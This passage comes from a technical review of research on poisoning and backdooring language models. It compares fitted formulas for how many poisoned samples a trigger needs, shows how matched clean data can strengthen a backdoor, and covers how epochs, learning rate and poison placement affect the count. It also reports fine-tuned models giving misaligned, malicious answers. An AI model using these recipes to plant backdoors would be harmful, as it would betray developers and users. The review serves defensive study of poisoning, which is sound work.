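For a success rate of 80%, ln(1/s) is 0.223. With 1,000 samples, ln(n/2) is 6.21, so the necessary number of poisoned samples, β, is ln(27.8) / 0.105, or about 32. With 100,000 samples, ln(n/2) is 10.82 and β is about 37. β grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n, so 100 times as much data requires only about five more poisoned samples.

But the experiments needed 50 to 90 samples, not 32 to 37. Rounding is a likely reason. The result is very sensitive to the constant printed as 0.9, whose unrounded value could be anything between 0.85 and 0.95.

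| Constant | Poisoned samples for 80% success, n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.90 | 32 | 35 | 37 |
| 0.94 | 54 | 59 | 63 |
| 0.95 | 65 | 71 | 76 |

A constant of 0.94 would fit the lower part of the observed range. Souly and colleagues report an average error of 0.008 (0.8 percentage points) for the formula, which also suggests that they rounded the constant after fitting. With the printed constant of 0.9 and a dataset of 1,000 samples, the formula gives a success rate of 91% at 40 poisoned samples, but the measured rate was still below 80%. A few errors of that size would push the average well above 0.008. Anyone who uses the formula as printed will underestimate the number of poisoned samples needed by at least a quarter.

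The formula for Llama has a different problem:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

As β grows, the exponent approaches zero and the success rate approaches 0.86, its upper limit. Yet Souly and colleagues describe a model trained on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, that complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests.

For Pythia, the fitted success rate is 0.0047^(0.37^β), which doesn't depend on n. Here β seems to be the number of fully poisoned batches, although the appendix defines it as the number of samples. The formula gives a success rate of about 90% for four batches, in line with the experiment. If β were the number of samples, four samples would be enough to reach that rate, which doesn't fit the other results.

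The double logarithm is also weak evidence about how dataset size matters. One of the researchers' criteria was that the chosen formula should include all the key quantities, so n could appear in it even if dataset size made no difference. Without any poison, the formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo gives a success rate of 2/n, so an unpoisoned model would switch to German less often if its fine-tuning dataset were larger. There is no obvious reason for this, and n affects the result in no other way.

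Three dataset sizes are too few to distinguish a double logarithm from other slow-growing functions. For a trillion-sample dataset, the printed formula gives 46 poisoned samples. A power law through the same values at 1,000 and 100,000 samples gives 63, and one with the worst-case exponent of 0.13 gives about 700. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions behave similarly over the range studied, and that small changes to the data or to the permitted operations can produce a different equation. The formulas are reasonable summaries of the experiments, but the measured range of 50 to 90 is more reliable than any number calculated from them.

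### Why the number might stay nearly constant

In some theories of learning, only the share of poison should matter. Halder and colleagues, who studied general damage to the model, start from a training objective that weights the losses on clean and poisoned data by their shares:

L = (1 − ε) × L_clean + ε × L_poison

If training finds the weights that minimise L, the result depends on the poison rate ε. The number of poisoned samples doesn't appear in the formula.

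A backdoor may be different because clean text almost never contains the trigger. Training on clean samples teaches the model to continue ordinary text, but provides few examples that contradict the planted association.

A simplified model shows how this could lead to either rule. Suppose that each poisoned sample strengthens the association by an amount a, and that each clean sample weakens it by a small fraction λ. After T samples, the strength of the association is approximately

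S = (aε/λ) × (1 − e^(−λT))

If clean samples weaken the association very little, so that λT is much less than 1, this simplifies to S ≈ aεT. Since εT is the number of poisoned samples, only the number matters. If λT is much greater than 1, the strength levels off at aε/λ and only the share matters. A backdoor's strength could therefore depend on the number of poisoned samples in small corpora and on their share in very large ones. Real backdoors appear more abruptly than in this model, but the model shows that the same process can produce both results.

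Souly and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. One direct test would be to add harmless documents that contain the trigger followed by normal text. If the necessary number of poisoned samples is nearly constant because of a lack of contradicting examples, it should rise as more of these documents are added. The experiments with more clean data support the explanation indirectly, because they suggest that λ is small for clean text in general.

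Another possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution. Souly and colleagues suggest that this could contribute, citing Bowen and colleagues' finding that larger models tend to be more susceptible to poisoning. But it can't be the whole explanation. In the runs with half and double the data, model size stayed the same, so the models couldn't offset the additional clean data by learning from fewer examples, yet the attack took about the same number of poisoned documents. These runs don't rule out a small contribution.

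The researchers suggested that the number of gradient steps that include poison might also matter, after finding that densely packed poison was less efficient. When a large corpus contains only 250 poisoned documents, nearly every one falls in a different batch. The number of poisoned steps is then almost the same as the number of poisoned documents, so the main experiment can't separate their effects.

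Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, looked for a mathematical explanation by analysing a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a share π of the points in one class, shifts them by a trigger of strength α and gives them the wrong label. The attack's success depends on πα² if the neuron can't adapt its internal features to the data, and on πα⁴ if it can. If the share falls 100-fold, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong for the same success in the first case, but only 3.2 times as strong in the second.

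This helps to explain why a tiny share of poison can be enough, but not why the number of poisoned samples needed would stay constant. If the trigger's strength α stays the same, πα⁴ stays the same only if the share π does, so the poison count would have to grow in proportion to the dataset. For the same number of samples to work in a dataset 22 times as large, the trigger would have to be about 2.2 times as strong, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every size. The analysis also assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible solution, so it describes the amount of poison only as a share of the data.

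### Other backdoors need very different numbers

Later fine-tuning studies also found that the count matters more than the share, but the number needed varied widely. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) trained models to give a short planted reply after a trigger. With more than about 50 poisoned samples, the models gave the reply almost every time. This threshold was similar for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 samples and for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

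*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to take an unwanted extra action. The study varied the numbers of poisoned and clean samples separately over 161 runs, and counted a run as successful if the attack's success rate reached 90%. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned samples, and success became common from about 1,000. Grouping the runs by share instead showed no steady trend. However, the clean data increased only fourfold, to 3,181 samples. Even then, 750 poisoned samples made up 19% of the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show what happens at very low shares.

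At the other extreme, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that about 20 poisoned samples were enough to backdoor a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. The average success rate rose from 31% with 15 poisoned samples to about 94% with 24, the top of the range. Near the threshold, the result depended heavily on which samples the researchers happened to choose. With 22 samples, the standard deviation across three seeds was about 22 percentage points.

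More complicated triggers can need far more samples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) used triggers that work only if several strings all appear in the input. After training on 10,000 samples, some runs hadn't learned a nine-string trigger, and most hadn't learned a ten-string one.

Hu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned documents to link a rare string to a specific command in a 4-billion-parameter model. After post-training, the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. With roughly 500,000 poisoned documents and the same seed, it did so on 20% of prompts. The choice of trigger also made a large difference: with the same command and roughly 500,000 documents, a trigger made of text that can occur naturally gave an average of 92.7%.

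| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned samples needed | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Fine-tuned adapter | 18–19 | 50% average success rate |
| Tan and colleagues | Short reply, fine-tuning | About 50 | Reply appears almost always |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50–90 | 80% success rate |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, pretraining | 100–250 | Perplexity rise above 50 |
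| Pallakonda and colleagues | Unwanted action, fine-tuning | 750–1,000 | 90% success rate |
| Hu and colleagues | Specific command after a rare string, pretraining | More than 500,000 | 50% on Pass@32 after post-training |

The measures of success differ, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Hu and colleagues also tested their models after post-training, which may have weakened the backdoors. Still, the number of poisoned samples needed is clearly not always 250. This doesn't contradict the count rule, which is only that the number needed for a given backdoor hardly changes with the amount of clean data. Hu and colleagues couldn't test that rule in these runs because they used a single corpus size.

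### Poison without a trigger

The count rule may not apply to poison that is meant to change a model's ordinary behaviour. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour one company over a competitor without a trigger, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. They used the same poison rates at every size, between 0.001% and 0.1% of tokens. At a given rate, the largest model therefore trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

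Before fine-tuning, the effect was roughly the same at every model size, especially at the higher poisoning rates, as expected if the share of poisoned samples drives the effect. If only the number mattered, the largest model should have shown a much stronger preference. A plausible reason the share matters is that ordinary web text also discusses well-known companies, so a larger corpus contains more text that competes with the poison.

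The preference may also have been close to its maximum already, or larger models may have been harder to influence. Graf and colleagues drew the poison for each run from only 40 short texts, so the larger models saw more repetitions of the same material, which may have taught them less than new examples would have. Training the largest model on the same number of poisoned tokens as the smallest would help separate these explanations.

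General damage to a model also seems to depend on the share of poisoned samples. Halder and colleagues' power law relates the loss of quality on clean text to the poison rate, and in their experiments clean and poisoned text had competing effects on the same predictions. They used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do because they wanted to measure overall damage. A developer worried about low-quality or misleading text therefore has more reason to focus on this share than one worried about a hidden trigger.

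### The range of the experiments

The largest model Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters. The later pretraining studies used smaller models, of up to 4 billion parameters in Hu and colleagues' study and 1.3 billion in Graf and colleagues'. Anthropic says it is still unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code or bypassing safety training. Souly and colleagues simulated some safety training but didn't put their models through realistic post-training.

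The size of the corpus could matter as much as the size of the model. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is about 58 times as large as the largest one used in the experiments, and an effect too small to notice there could become important at that scale. In the simplified model above, suppose that clean data weakened the backdoor by only 5% over 260 billion tokens. At the same rate, an attacker would need about five and a half times as many documents over 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,400 instead of 250. The number would no longer be near-constant, but it would still be far below the roughly 14,000 that a fixed share would require.

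## Checking whether added clean data weakens or strengthens the effect

Adding clean samples can turn an apparently harmless set of poisoned samples into a working backdoor, but it can also make a learned behaviour disappear. The near-constant count of poisoned samples therefore doesn't hold for poisoning in general. Before generalising from a small dataset, an experimenter needs to know whether clean data strengthens or weakens the effect being studied.

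### Poison that works only when diluted

Clarke and colleagues call the strengthening effect homeopathic learning, after the belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger. Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the trait isn't visible in them. They told Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, to answer in German and gave it prompts that contained a particular first name, the trigger, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so the training data contained no German. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists and asked it ordinary questions with and without the name.

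After training on 5,000 poisoned samples alone, the model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean samples, number lists that the original model had written for prompts with other names or no name. With these added, the model answered in German for 72% of the questions containing the trigger and none of the others.

To check whether the larger dataset's extra gradient steps were responsible, the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned samples for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took, and still got 0% German answers. Training on 100,000 poisoned samples without any clean data gave at most 4%, and German answers were about as common after unfamiliar names as after the trigger. The researchers ran the step control only at the two ends of the curve, so extra steps could still explain some of its shape in between.

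Another test kept the dataset at 30,000 samples and varied the poisoned share. The model gave no German answers when the data was all clean or all poisoned, and the average rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned. In a second, independent set of runs, the same 30% mixture gave only 36.7%, and the peak was at 35% poisoned. The rate seems to rise and then fall reliably as the poisoned share grows, but the height and exact position of the peak don't seem reliable.

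The effect doesn't require subliminal learning. In a test with bird names, the poisoned samples gave 19th-century American names that are no longer in use, and the clean samples gave names from the same period that are still in use. The researchers measured how often the model's answers to unrelated questions sounded as if they came from the 19th century. With 600 poisoned samples alone, 8.1% of Qwen3-8B's answers to prompts containing the trigger did. With 20,000 clean samples added, the figure was 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it, a 4-billion-parameter model from Google.

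These percentages are probably too high, because the model that judged the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers that it had counted as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. The control for training steps is also weaker here. Gemma trained on 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean samples for the same number of steps got 7.7%. So clean data and long training aren't enough without sufficient poison, but that run doesn't test what 600 poisoned samples alone would do with longer training.

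Two other experiments avoid the problem because every run took the same number of steps. In one, a small image classifier learned from 500 mislabelled digits that carried a visual mark, and the researchers tested it on marked digits from classes they had not poisoned. It misread 9.8% of these, and 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 unmarked, correctly labelled digits from the poisoned classes. Adding 9,000 digits from the unpoisoned classes instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

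The other experiment used 970 samples per run. The poisoned samples contained answers that exploited a grading rule, under a system prompt that asked for such answers. Before fine-tuning, 4.3% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were harmful or malicious. This rose to 6.7% when all 970 samples were poisoned, and to 15.7% when only 20% were.

### A two-feature explanation

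Every poisoned number list has two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). They always occur together, so the poisoned data doesn't show whether German goes with the task or the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues model this with ridge regression, which fits a line to data while penalising large coefficients. Let b_task and b_trigger be the amounts of the trait that the model attributes to each feature, where 1 is the full trait. If the clean samples involve exactly the same task, training minimises

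n_p × (1 − b_task − b_trigger)² + n_c × b_task² + a × b_task² + c × b_trigger²

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples. The first term is the error on the poisoned samples, which have both the task and the name and should show the full trait. The second is the error on the clean samples, which have only the task and should not show the trait. The last two terms penalise moving away from the original model. The task shapes the whole prompt and answer, while the name is only a word, so a small change to the task's coefficient has a large effect. The task's penalty, a, is therefore much smaller than the name's penalty, c. The researchers used a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration.

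With no clean data, the cheapest way to fit the poison is to attribute c/a = 30 times as much of the trait to the task as to the trigger. An ordinary question may contain the name but has no list to continue, so only b_trigger matters there, and the model answers in English. Each clean sample adds 1 to the cost of b_task². After 100,000 of them that cost is 100,050, against 1,500 for the trigger, and nearly all of the trait moves to the trigger. The solution is

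b_trigger = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

| Poisoned samples | Clean samples | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

For clean data that resembles the poison less closely, n_c is multiplied by a similarity q between 0 and 1. Unrelated data has a q of 0 and changes nothing. This fits the German experiment, where replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers gave a rate of 0%. Replacing only half of the lists gave 28.4% with one source of answers and 10.4% with another, compared with 33.6% when all the lists stayed in place. The formula also fits the nine settings in which the researchers removed the names from all samples, since none of those models answered in German.

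Measurements inside two of the models also suggest that adding clean data strengthens the effect. A direct instruction to answer in German moved Qwen3-8B's internal activity by 736 units at one late layer. In a model trained only on 100,000 poisoned samples, activity moved towards German by about 100 units on prompts with the trigger and 51 on prompts without it, too little to change the answers. In a model trained on a mixture of poisoned and clean samples, activity moved towards German by 600 units with the trigger and hardly at all without it.

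The regression is still only a rough model. For a dataset of fixed size, it puts the peak at a poisoned share of √q/(1 + √q). A peak at 30% would mean a q of about 0.18, which seems low for clean samples that differ from the poisoned ones mainly in the name. The regression also implies that training on poisoned samples alone never works, however many there are, but Gemma is an exception. It gave no German answers after training on 15,000 poisoned samples alone, but with 100,000 it answered 54–84% of triggered questions in German by the end of training, and with 200,000 it answered all of them in German. It still answered in English without the trigger.

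Very large amounts of clean data can weaken the backdoor again. With 500 poisoned samples and 50,000 clean ones, two Qwen runs each peaked at 16%, but with 200,000 clean samples they peaked at 0% and 2%. Clarke and colleagues link this to batches averaging less than one poisoned sample. One poisoned sample per batch can't be a general minimum, because Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in pretraining when nearly every batch contained no poison.

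Fine-tuning a small model on the suspicious samples alone is the test that takes the least compute, but here it would have given a false negative for a dataset that produces a reliable backdoor in normal use. Testing without clean data can also distort a comparison between models. With 100,000 poisoned samples and no clean data, Gemma looks highly vulnerable and Qwen almost immune, yet both learn the backdoor once the data includes matched clean samples.

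### Damage to general quality

Adding clean data weakens the poison's effect when the harm is a general loss of quality. Halder and colleagues found that this loss (Δ) follows a power law in the poison rate (ε), Δ ≈ C × ε^a. The exponent a isn't a whole number, which is surprising because a simple argument predicts 2.

Take a model with a single weight w, and suppose the loss on clean text is ½hw², a smooth valley with its lowest point at w = 0. A small share ε of poison adds a pull of strength g, so training minimises roughly

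½hw² + εgw

The minimum is now at w = −εg/h, so the weight has moved by an amount proportional to ε. The loss on clean text rises by only ε²g²/(2h), because that loss is nearly flat close to its minimum. Halving the poison rate therefore cuts this increase to a quarter. Halder and colleagues proved the same for any number of weights, provided that the losses are smooth and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum.

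Different exponents give very different predictions at low poison rates. The table shows what three exponents would predict for smaller amounts of poison, assuming that 1% poison raises perplexity by 5%. The exponents 1.2 and 0.7 are illustrative, not measured.

| Exponent a | Rise at 1% poison | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (smooth model) | 5% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
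| 0.7 | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |

Someone who measured the damage at 1% and used the square law to predict the damage at 0.01% would underestimate it by a factor of 40 if the true exponent were 1.2, and by a factor of 400 if it were 0.7.

One reason for a lower exponent is that developers stop training before the model reaches the bottom of the valley. On a slope, a small move changes the loss in proportion to its size, which gives an exponent of 1. To explain values that aren't whole numbers, Halder and colleagues point to directions in which the loss surface is almost flat. Training settles the steep directions quickly and the flat ones very slowly, and poison moves the weights furthest along the flat ones. If the error from unfinished clean learning shrinks with training time T as T^(−β), while the influence of the poison grows as T^γ, the damage at the point where the two effects balance has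 the exponent

a = 2β/(β + γ)

For example, a is about 1.33 when β = 1 and γ = 0.5. This is a hypothesis about language models, and it assumes that training happens to stop near the balance point. The researchers found evidence of enough nearly flat directions in one model with 168 million parameters.

The poison rate is the natural measure for damage to general quality because every clean batch helps to repair the model's predictions of ordinary text. Clean data does little to undo a backdoor, for which the number of poisoned examples matters more. Doubling both the clean and the poisoned data leaves the balance between them roughly unchanged. However, the rate doesn't fully determine the damage to general quality, since the values of C and a drift during a training run even when the rate is constant.

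The choice of measurement matters as much as the content of the poison. Halder and colleagues' poisoned samples contained a trigger followed by gibberish or French, so they could have used the same models to study backdoors, and the number of poisoned samples would then have been the more useful variable.

Their simplified mathematical model also includes a case in which dilution offers less protection. The model has many separate things to learn, and each sample is about one of them. If each has plenty of samples, the clean ones average out the poison. If each has only a few, one poisoned sample can ruin what the model learns about that item, and the poison rate ε determines how many items are affected. In one setting, the damage grows in proportion to ε when data is plentiful but with the square root of ε when it is scarce. Cutting the poison rate tenfold when data is scarce therefore reduces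 the damage only about threefold.

### When a minimum share is needed

Models don't learn some material at all if it makes up too small a share of the training data, even when it is repeated many times. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on facts rather than poison. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies recalled almost nothing when they made up 10–25% of the data, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on four times as many biographies stayed near zero up to 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. The jump also appeared in the loss, so it wasn't just an effect of how accuracy was measured.

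More exposures barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the data, the researchers trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, until it had processed each biography about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. At shares above 40%, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the biographies' share, so the total number of exposures stayed about the same, consistent with a count rule. At lower shares, the number of steps rose much faster and the count rule no longer held.

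Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model with too few parameters to store everything does best by storing whatever reduces its loss most per unit of capacity. A rarely needed fact reduces loss less than better predictions of web text do, so the model doesn't store the fact until its frequency passes a threshold. The theory predicts that this threshold falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 1.28. In an experiment with biographies of different frequencies, the exponent was 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare.

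A threshold of 30% is consistent with the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with a few poisoned documents per billion tokens, because the relevant share is the share for each thing learned. The 30% was spread over 320,000 people, so each biography made up only about one token in a million. The poison in Souly and colleagues' largest model was 1.6 tokens in a million, all of it teaching the same behaviour, and that model was far larger than the one trained on the biographies. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the share per biography matters by discarding some of the biographies while keeping their total share of the data fixed. When they kept half, accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model rose from near zero to 37%, because each remaining biography appeared twice as often.

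If the share of poisoned samples needed for an attack falls as models grow, the number needed could look fixed when the corpus grows with the model. Suppose that the necessary share is proportional to model size to the power −1.15, and the corpus is proportional to model size. The necessary number of samples is the share times the corpus, so it is proportional to model size to the power −0.15. Across a 22-fold increase in model size, it would fall by just over a third, which could easily look like a constant. Only runs that change the corpus and keep the model the same, such as Souly and colleagues' runs with half and double the data, can distinguish a share threshold from a fixed count.

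### Shares of bad data and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a model learns from narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, when GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. It usually changes the model's ordinary behaviour without needing a trigger, so diluting the training data with clean examples might matter.

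Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 samples with different shares of bad data. The lowest shares at which their test detected misalignment were 25% for subtly wrong health advice and 75% for insecure code. Bad data began to affect the model at smaller shares. An internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active with as little as 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still 0%.

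Because the dataset always had 6,000 samples, 25% also means 1,500 bad samples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their number from the effect of their share. Clarke and colleagues came closer in a smaller experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 samples of risky financial advice, and 19–25% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they kept those samples and added 30,000 ordinary instruction samples, the rate fell to 3.4–6.4%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%, so dilution removed the effect.

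They then put a trigger on the 1,500 bad samples and added the same kind and amount of clean data. The model gave misaligned answers to 49–54% of questions when the trigger was present, and about as rarely as the original model when it was absent. There were only two runs per condition, and the trigger was itself an instruction to be malicious, which may have strengthened the effect. A meaningless tag also worked as a trigger, producing misaligned answers to 39–44% of questions, but that test used 6,000 bad samples.

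Mixing in harmless data can suppress misbehaviour on ordinary prompts but leave it in place when a prompt resembles the bad training data, so a change of topic or context can act as an unplanned trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat answers, then tested them both on ordinary prompts and with a system prompt about coding. On average, misalignment under the coding prompt rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at a middle share, and on others it appeared abruptly past a threshold. A threshold measured on ordinary prompts may therefore not apply to prompts that resemble the bad training data.

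Not every study finds that adding clean data weakens the effect much. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated chat data slightly reduced misalignment in some cases but didn't remove it, and the topic of the bad advice mattered far more. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 samples with 10–90% correct answers and recommend that at least 50% be correct. Their paper is hard to rely on because it describes the effect of 10–25% incorrect data as insignificant in one place and as a dramatic loss of safety in another.

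*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that measured rates also depend on the judge, the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned, the dataset and the model. Some answers appear misaligned only because fine-tuning has made the model less capable. A figure such as 25% is therefore specific to one experimental setup, and there is no good reason to apply it to another model.

### How to tell which effect it is

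Four training runs are enough for a first diagnosis. The first uses a mixture of poisoned and clean samples, the second uses only the poisoned samples from that mixture, the third uses the same poisoned samples with four times as much clean data, and the fourth uses four times as much of both. The table compares the last three runs with the first.

| Poison alone | Four times the clean data | Four times as much of both | Probable kind of effect | What to hold fixed at larger scale |
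|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | About the same | Stronger, unless already at the ceiling | Backdoor that clean data hardly affects | Poison count |
| Weak or absent | Stronger | Stronger | Backdoor that needs contrasting clean data | Poison count, and the amount and type of matched clean data |
| Stronger | Weaker | About the same | Loss of quality or change in ordinary behaviour | Poison rate, and the stage of training |
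| Strong | Near zero | About the same | Minimum share | Poison rate, tested on both sides of the threshold |

Runs with more data take more gradient steps, so the starting mixture needs a second run with as many steps as the longest one. It's worth repeating the test with clean data that closely matches the poisoned samples and with clean data that doesn't, since only the matched kind produced the German backdoor. Testing only a fourfold change in data may miss a threshold beyond that range, or a slow decline that becomes important over a 1,000-fold increase.

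Answers to prompts with and without the trigger need separate scores, because one dataset can fall into two rows of the table. In the financial-advice experiment, ordinary instruction data removed the misbehaviour on ordinary prompts but left it at about 50% on prompts with the trigger. An average over both kinds of prompt would have hidden this difference.

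## Separating dataset size from epochs, learning rate and order

Two datasets can contain the same poisoned samples and still expose a model to them a different number of times. Suppose a researcher puts 50 poisoned samples into a set of 1,000 and the same 50 into a set of 100,000, then trains a model on each in batches of 32. An epoch on the small set takes less compute, so the researcher runs ten epochs on it and only one on the large set. The first model therefore has 500 exposures to poisoned samples and the second has 50. If the attack works on the first model and fails on the second, the cause could be this difference in exposures rather than dilution by the clean data.

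The number of gradient steps that contain poison also differs. A batch from the small set has about an 81% chance of containing at least one poisoned sample (1 − 0.95^32), so about 25 of the roughly 31 steps in an epoch contain poison, or about 250 over ten epochs. In the large set, nearly every poisoned sample is the only one in its batch, so about 50 steps contain poison. Both sets have the same number of poisoned samples, but training on the small set involves ten times as many exposures to them and five times as many poisoned steps.

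Training for one epoch on each set makes the number of poisoned exposures equal, but the small set still has 25 poisoned steps and the large set 50, because the small set has more poisoned examples in each batch.

Souly and colleagues avoided the first problem in their fine-tuning experiments by training for one epoch in every run. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they also set the batch size to 1, so each poisoned sample had its own gradient step whatever the dataset size. The Llama runs used batches of 32, so 100 poisoned samples would fall into about 30 steps in the smallest dataset and about 98 in the largest. If the number of poisoned steps matters, the extra steps in the largest dataset could have hidden some dilution. The GPT-3.5 Turbo runs are therefore cleaner evidence that the number of poisoned samples needed is nearly constant.

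### Learning rate

The learning rate can affect the number of poisoned samples an attack needs more than a hundredfold change in dataset size does. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers scale the learning rate with a multiplier. When Souly and colleagues raised the multiplier from 1 to 16 on datasets of 1,000 samples, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20, a factor of 4.5. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples at a fixed multiplier changed the number by a factor of 1.8 at most. Attacks on Llama also needed more poisoned samples at lower learning rates, on datasets of 10,000 samples.

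Raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of samples needed by only a factor of 4.5. Between those two learning rates, the number needed was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the learning rate.

Changing the dataset size can also unintentionally change the learning rate. Many training runs begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its full value. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, used a warm-up of 50 steps, which is negligible in their runs on a million sequences. But one epoch on 1,000 samples in batches of 32 lasts only 31 steps. With the same warm-up, that run would end before reaching the full learning rate and would average about a third of it. A run on 100,000 samples would complete the warm-up in under 2% of its steps. The backdoor might then look stronger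 in the larger dataset only because the model learned from the poison at a higher rate. Making the warm-up a fixed share of each run avoids this.

### Poison density within a batch

Souly and colleagues tested whether the density and frequency of poisoned batches matter by resuming Pythia's pretraining from its halfway point for 100 steps. They put poison into every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and made it 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. At a given density, the spacing between poisoned batches hardly changed the number of poisoned samples needed to reach a given success rate, but denser batches required more samples for the same rate.

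Pythia's batches hold 1,024 samples, so 1,000 poisoned samples take about ten steps at 10% density and only two at 50%. This result led Souly and colleagues to suggest that the number of successive gradient steps on poison matters. One possible reason is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The widely used AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a batch with five times as much poison doesn't move the weights five times as far. Souly and colleagues didn't test this mechanism.

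They expect the density of poisoned samples within a batch to be unimportant in real attacks, where a batch would rarely contain more than one. Density is more of a problem in small experiments, which often use poison rates of 5% or 10%. When the dataset grows but the number of poisoned samples stays fixed, those samples are spread over more training steps and each may have a larger effect, which could offset a real dilution effect.

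### Poison at the beginning, the end or throughout

Most experiments shuffle the poison evenly through the data. Souly and colleagues also tried putting it all at the beginning or the end of Llama's fine-tuning, and found that even spacing worked best. Poison at the end worked well with 100 or more samples, but 20 were not enough. Their account of poison at the beginning is inconsistent. They write in the text that 20 samples were enough, but in a chart caption that early poison was mostly ineffective. A weak result for early poison would be unsurprising, because later clean training can weaken a backdoor.

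When the poisoned samples came late in training, the number the attack needed also depended on how much clean data came before them. It needed fewer after the short clean phase of a 1,000-sample run than after the longer one of a 10,000-sample run. The researchers had no good explanation, but suspected that clean fine-tuning had moved the weights to a point from which the backdoor was harder to learn. Dataset size therefore matters when the poison comes late, even though it hardly matters when the same samples are shuffled.

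When Souly and colleagues replaced the constant learning rate with one that fell linearly, evenly spread poison worked about as well as before, but poison at the end became much less effective because the learning rate was so low by then. For a fixed number of samples at the end, the average learning rate is lower in a larger dataset. Suppose the last 200 samples of a run are 100 poisoned ones and their 100 matching refusals, and the learning rate falls to zero. In a run of 1,000 samples, they are the final 20%, and their average learning rate is 10% of the starting value. In a run of 10,000, they are the final 2%, and the average is 1%. The learning rate for the poison is therefore ten times lower in the larger dataset, even though both schedules look identical when plotted against the share of training completed. Evenly spread poison gets half the starting rate on average in both runs.

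Copies of Pythia from early and late in pretraining all needed about four fully poisoned batches to learn the German backdoor when trained at the same learning rate. When each copy was trained at its original learning rate instead, the number of batches stayed roughly the same, but the results from the earliest copy, which had the highest rate, became noisier.

Counting in whole batches could have hidden moderate differences, though, since a model that needed 3,100 samples and one that needed 4,000 would both have taken four batches. The Llama experiments used tens or hundreds of poisoned samples, a range where an effect of earlier clean training is easier to see.

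### Poisoning experiments that vary the number of epochs

The most detailed figures on epochs come from Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned models on about 500 samples from each of ten classification tasks and added 100 poisoned samples with false labels. The poisoned samples trained the models to classify any text that mentioned a chosen phrase as positive. The researchers then tested the models on negative texts from 13 other tasks, with the phrase inserted.

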